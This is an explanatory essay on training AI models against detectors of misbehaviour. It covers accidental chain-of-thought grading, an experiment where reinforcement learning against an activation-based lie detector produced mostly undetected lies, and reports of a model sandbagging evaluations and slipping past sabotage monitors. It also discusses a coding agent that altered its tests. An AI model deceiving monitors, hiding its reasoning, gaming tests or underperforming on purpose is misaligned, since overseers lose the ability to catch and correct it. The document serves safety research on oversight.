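OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it found that it had done so by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that some graders, the language models whose scores help to set the reward, had access to the chains of thought of models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* describes a similar mistake at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

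OpenAI looked for damage and found no clear sign of it. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores. A standard measure of monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can recognise misbehaviour from what a model writes and does, also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and said it removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

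The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed rare statements. Suppose the affected grader scored 15,000 of a million training attempts, and the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those 15,000. Lowering the scores of those 15 attempts could have taught the model to stop mentioning the goal without affecting anything else in its reasoning. The monitorability score would not have changed, and OpenAI would have lost evidence that the model had such a goal. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed statements of this kind.

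The reviewer points out that reinforcement learning on leading models is so extensive that even fifteen examples in a million may exceed the training in almost all published research on the question. OpenAI's experiments tested more affected samples than its released models had, in all but one case, and found no substantial change in the properties they measured. Those properties included how confident the reasoning sounded, which may respond to training at a different speed from rare admissions.

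Hiding a model's reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect that reasoning. Rewards based only on the model's outputs can still change how it reasons, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs may learn to leave out the same things.

### Training against a detector that reads activations

A detector can also read a model's activations instead of its words. Cundy and Gleave tested whether such a detector makes a model honest or teaches it to lie undetected. They used 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

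The experiment had four steps:

1. Cundy and Gleave trained a detector on 5% of the examples, with correct labels. It learned to recognise deceptive answers from a language model's activations.
2. They ran the detector on the other examples and simulated people's preferences between the two answers. The simulated labellers usually preferred a lie if the detector missed it and the truth if the detector caught the lie.
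3. They trained a model on these preferences.
4. A second language model judged how often the trained model's answers were deceptive. Its judgements agreed with people's 91% of the time.

The preferences came from assigning 1 point to a truthful answer, −1 to a lie that the detector caught and 2 to a lie that it missed. If the detector catches a share *r* of lies, the average lie earns:

2(1 − *r*) − *r* = 2 − 3*r*

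This is less than 1 whenever *r* is above one third. If a detector catches half of all lies, the average lie earns 0.5 points and the truth earns 1. But a model can still earn more by lying if it finds a kind of lie that the detector rarely catches. A lie caught only 5% of the time earns 1.85 points.

Reinforcement learning did find such lies. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training favoured those with the highest scores. When the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. Models were much more honest when trained with better detectors or with direct preference optimization (DPO), a different method that learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. The table gives results for three of the trained models on the same 100 questions.

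| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across realistic detectors, fewer than 25% of the DPO-trained model's answers were deceptive. DPO probably did better than reinforcement learning with a weak detector because the model never tried out its own answers during training, so it had little chance to discover which lies worked.

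The detector's threshold could determine whether training teaches concealment. The detector caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at 1%. An operator who wants to save reviewers' time would choose the lower false positive rate, but the detector then misses enough lies for reinforcement learning to exploit.

A penalty for change can make up for a weak detector. The reinforcement learning maximised:

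*J* = *R* − *βD*

Here *R* is the reward, *D* measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of a reference model, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, training with *β* below 0.05 produced models for which about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Larger values reduced deception towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, *β* mattered much less. But developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller values of *β*, so Cundy and Gleave doubt that this protection is practical for the largest models.

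Most answers from the model that was deceptive 93% of the time scored below the detector's threshold, but many of these still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more deceptive answers but also flagged more truthful ones.

Cundy and Gleave measured evasion by running the detector on the original model's activations, not on those of the newly trained one. The deceptive models had therefore found answers that the detector rated as honest based on the original model's activations. The experiment didn't test whether training would also teach a model to change its own activations, so it is weaker evidence about hidden thoughts than it may seem.

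The researchers did not train the model on a ready-made habit of evasion, but they also designed the rewards to favour undetected lies, so the experiment only partly answers the objection to *Sleeper Agents*. It is uncertain whether larger models would behave the same way. Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They expect detectors to become more accurate as models grow, but also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

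Other researchers have trained with activation-based detectors and got the improvement they wanted. Cundy and Gleave cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced flattery by using such a detector to penalise it when choosing among a model's answers.

In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, Neel Nanda suggests when training on detections is likely to work. Training tends to find the easiest way to raise the reward, so the detector has to be very robust if a model can do well on a task only by defeating it. If the model could do equally well by behaving as intended, the detector only has to make the bad solution harder to learn than the good one. On this view, it is safer to use a detector to steer a model between two equally rewarding solutions than to suppress behaviour that the rest of the training rewards.

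### What to do with a detection

Suppose a detector finds 40 cases in which the coding agent altered its tests. The operator can use them in three ways:

| Use of the 40 cases | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find and repair the cause | Removes the reason to cheat | Takes time, and staff may not find the cause |
| Penalise the cases in training | Acts quickly, even if nobody understands the cause | Favours cheats that the detector misses |
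| Only count them | Keeps the detector useful as a test | Leaves the agent cheating |

Repair is usually the best choice when possible. Staff might discover that the agent had permission to edit the test files, and remove that permission. Trying to cheat this way would then earn no reward, whether or not the detector noticed it.

Repair can still favour models that evade the detector. If the operator tries 20 repairs and keeps the one followed by the fewest detections, that repair may have made the cheating harder to detect. But choosing one of 20 repairs conveys at most log₂20, or about 4.3, bits of information from the detector. Reinforcement learning uses the detector's output on thousands of attempts, so it favours evasion far more strongly.

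An operator who trains on detections can keep a second detector out of training to check the result. Suppose the training detector flags 200 cases and the reserved one flags 150. After training, the first flags only 10. If the reserved detector now flags 8, the agent probably cheats less. If it still flags 140, the agent has probably learned to avoid the first detector. The comparison fails if both detectors miss the same cheats. Cundy and Gleave recommend a reserved monitor even when the detector used in training is accurate.

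Researchers disagree about whether detectors that read activations should always be kept out of training. One commenter on Nanda's post argued for keeping them out because activations are the last thing left to check. An operator who trains on a model's outputs can still check its reasoning, and one who trains on its reasoning can still check its activations. After training on the activations, a lack of alarms might only mean that the activations have become misleading. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it causes concealment.

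Nanda replied that there are many ways to read activations, and that training that defeats one detector may leave others working. He worries more about retraining a detector repeatedly while the model trains, because each new detector finds whatever signal remains and training then removes that too. If the detector stays fixed, the operator can probably train a fresh one afterwards. Another commenter thought that reinforcement learning against one detector would also defeat related ones. Nanda wants experiments to settle the question, and he doesn't yet trust any existing lie detector. If he is right not to, keeping these detectors out of training currently protects less than supporters of the practice hope.

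Keeping a detector out of training also leaves some failures uncorrected. If it finds serious misbehaviour in one task out of 10,000, and staff can't find the cause, a service that runs a million tasks a day will have about 100 such failures every day that the operator could have used as training examples. The operator can still use the detector to block harmful actions as they happen. Blocking doesn't change the model, as long as the blocked tasks don't later enter training as failures. For harms that a block can't prevent, training on the detections may be worth the risk, but only if another independent detector remains to check the result.

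### OpenAI's practice in late 2026

OpenAI's current guidelines combine these uses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

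The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's plan, under which developers should avoid rewarding reward hacks. They should adjust graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments, but not show those graders the models' reasoning. A live monitor should look for misaligned actions and be able to pause a run automatically, and developers should keep records that nobody can alter. OpenAI would therefore train on misbehaviour that graders detect in a model's actions, but keep the reasoning as a separate check. The training would still favour exploits that the graders miss. Developers can find those exploits in the reasoning only while models continue to write down what they are doing.

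Newer models may be revealing less in their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning inside ordinary text.

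In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but harder to interpret because Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was asked to evade, and that other evaluations also found Astra less likely to break safety and security restrictions. It concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

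Other changes could also have made Astra harder to monitor, so these results don't show that training on detections did. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, which repeat some of their internal processing. The experts mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, not that it had necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

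OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it measures monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and studies what affects it. A fall in monitorability that appears partway through training is easier to trace to a particular change than one discovered in a finished model.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an agreement for six people from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI will give them access to training data, partly trained models and records of how it intervened in training. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to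 remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.
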